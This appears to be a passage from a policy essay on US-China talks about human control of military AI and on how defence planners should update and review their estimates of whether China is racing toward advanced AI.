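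Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch major military operations by itself. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times reported that Xi spoke more broadly, saying the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

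TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Neither has said how anyone would monitor compliance. These gaps matter because the PLA wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies. An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is involved in each decision but has only six seconds to consider it. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

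Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement is more surprising from Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win, than it would be from Xi, whose government has called for AI governance for years.

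It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN, said both governments had confirmed it for the 27th. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on the 24th, proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If officials did meet, neither government seems to have announced a result. Trump and Xi have another chance to produce one at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

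Pre-release testing would be a sensible subject for the talks. Each country can already download and test many of the other's published models, so it could check some of the results without inspecting a laboratory. For now, the talks should barely change a planner's estimate of whether China is racing. An agreed list of military decisions that AI may not make would justify a larger change, and inspectors in a data centre would justify a much larger one.

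### How revision fails

Even with good indicators, planners can interpret every result as a threat, as Team B did. For example, an analyst might take large Chinese orders for H200 chips as proof that China is in a race and small orders as proof that it has a secret supply.

The earlier calculation offers a check against this. Before looking for the chip programme, the planner has a 25 per cent chance of finding it, which would raise her estimate to 0.72, and a 75 per cent chance of not finding it, which would lower her estimate to 0.16. The average is 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.30, the same as her starting estimate. If every possible result would raise an analyst's estimate, he has made a mistake, and writing down the estimate for each result beforehand makes it easy to spot. The check works equally well on an optimist who finds every result reassuring.

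Plans can also become outdated because nobody has to review them. Congress, for example, gave the Pentagon's steering committee no task after its first report. A planner could review assumptions about software every three months, since Chinese developers can release a much better model in that time. For a ship, she could tie each review to the next point when the Navy can still cancel or change the order cheaply. But regular reviews aren't enough. The Cold War agencies issued a new estimate of Soviet strategic forces every year and still repeated the same error for more than a decade. Each review should begin by comparing the last forecast with what happened.

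Revision is harder when budgets depend on the estimate. An office funded because China was racing will be slow to report that China isn't, just as the Air Force was slow to give up its claim of a missile gap. Other officials gain from a low estimate. A negotiator wants his summit to look successful, and someone who favours selling chips to China has a reason to play down what the chips could do. In Trump's cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured chip sales while Bessent has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ. Their positions don't show that either is wrong about China, but neither should set the percentages alone.

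Congress could weaken the incentive by deciding in advance which spending would continue if the estimate were lowered. The Navy's defence against drones and repairs to weak networks would continue. A state AGI project would lose its funding, so the officials running it should not judge whether China is racing.
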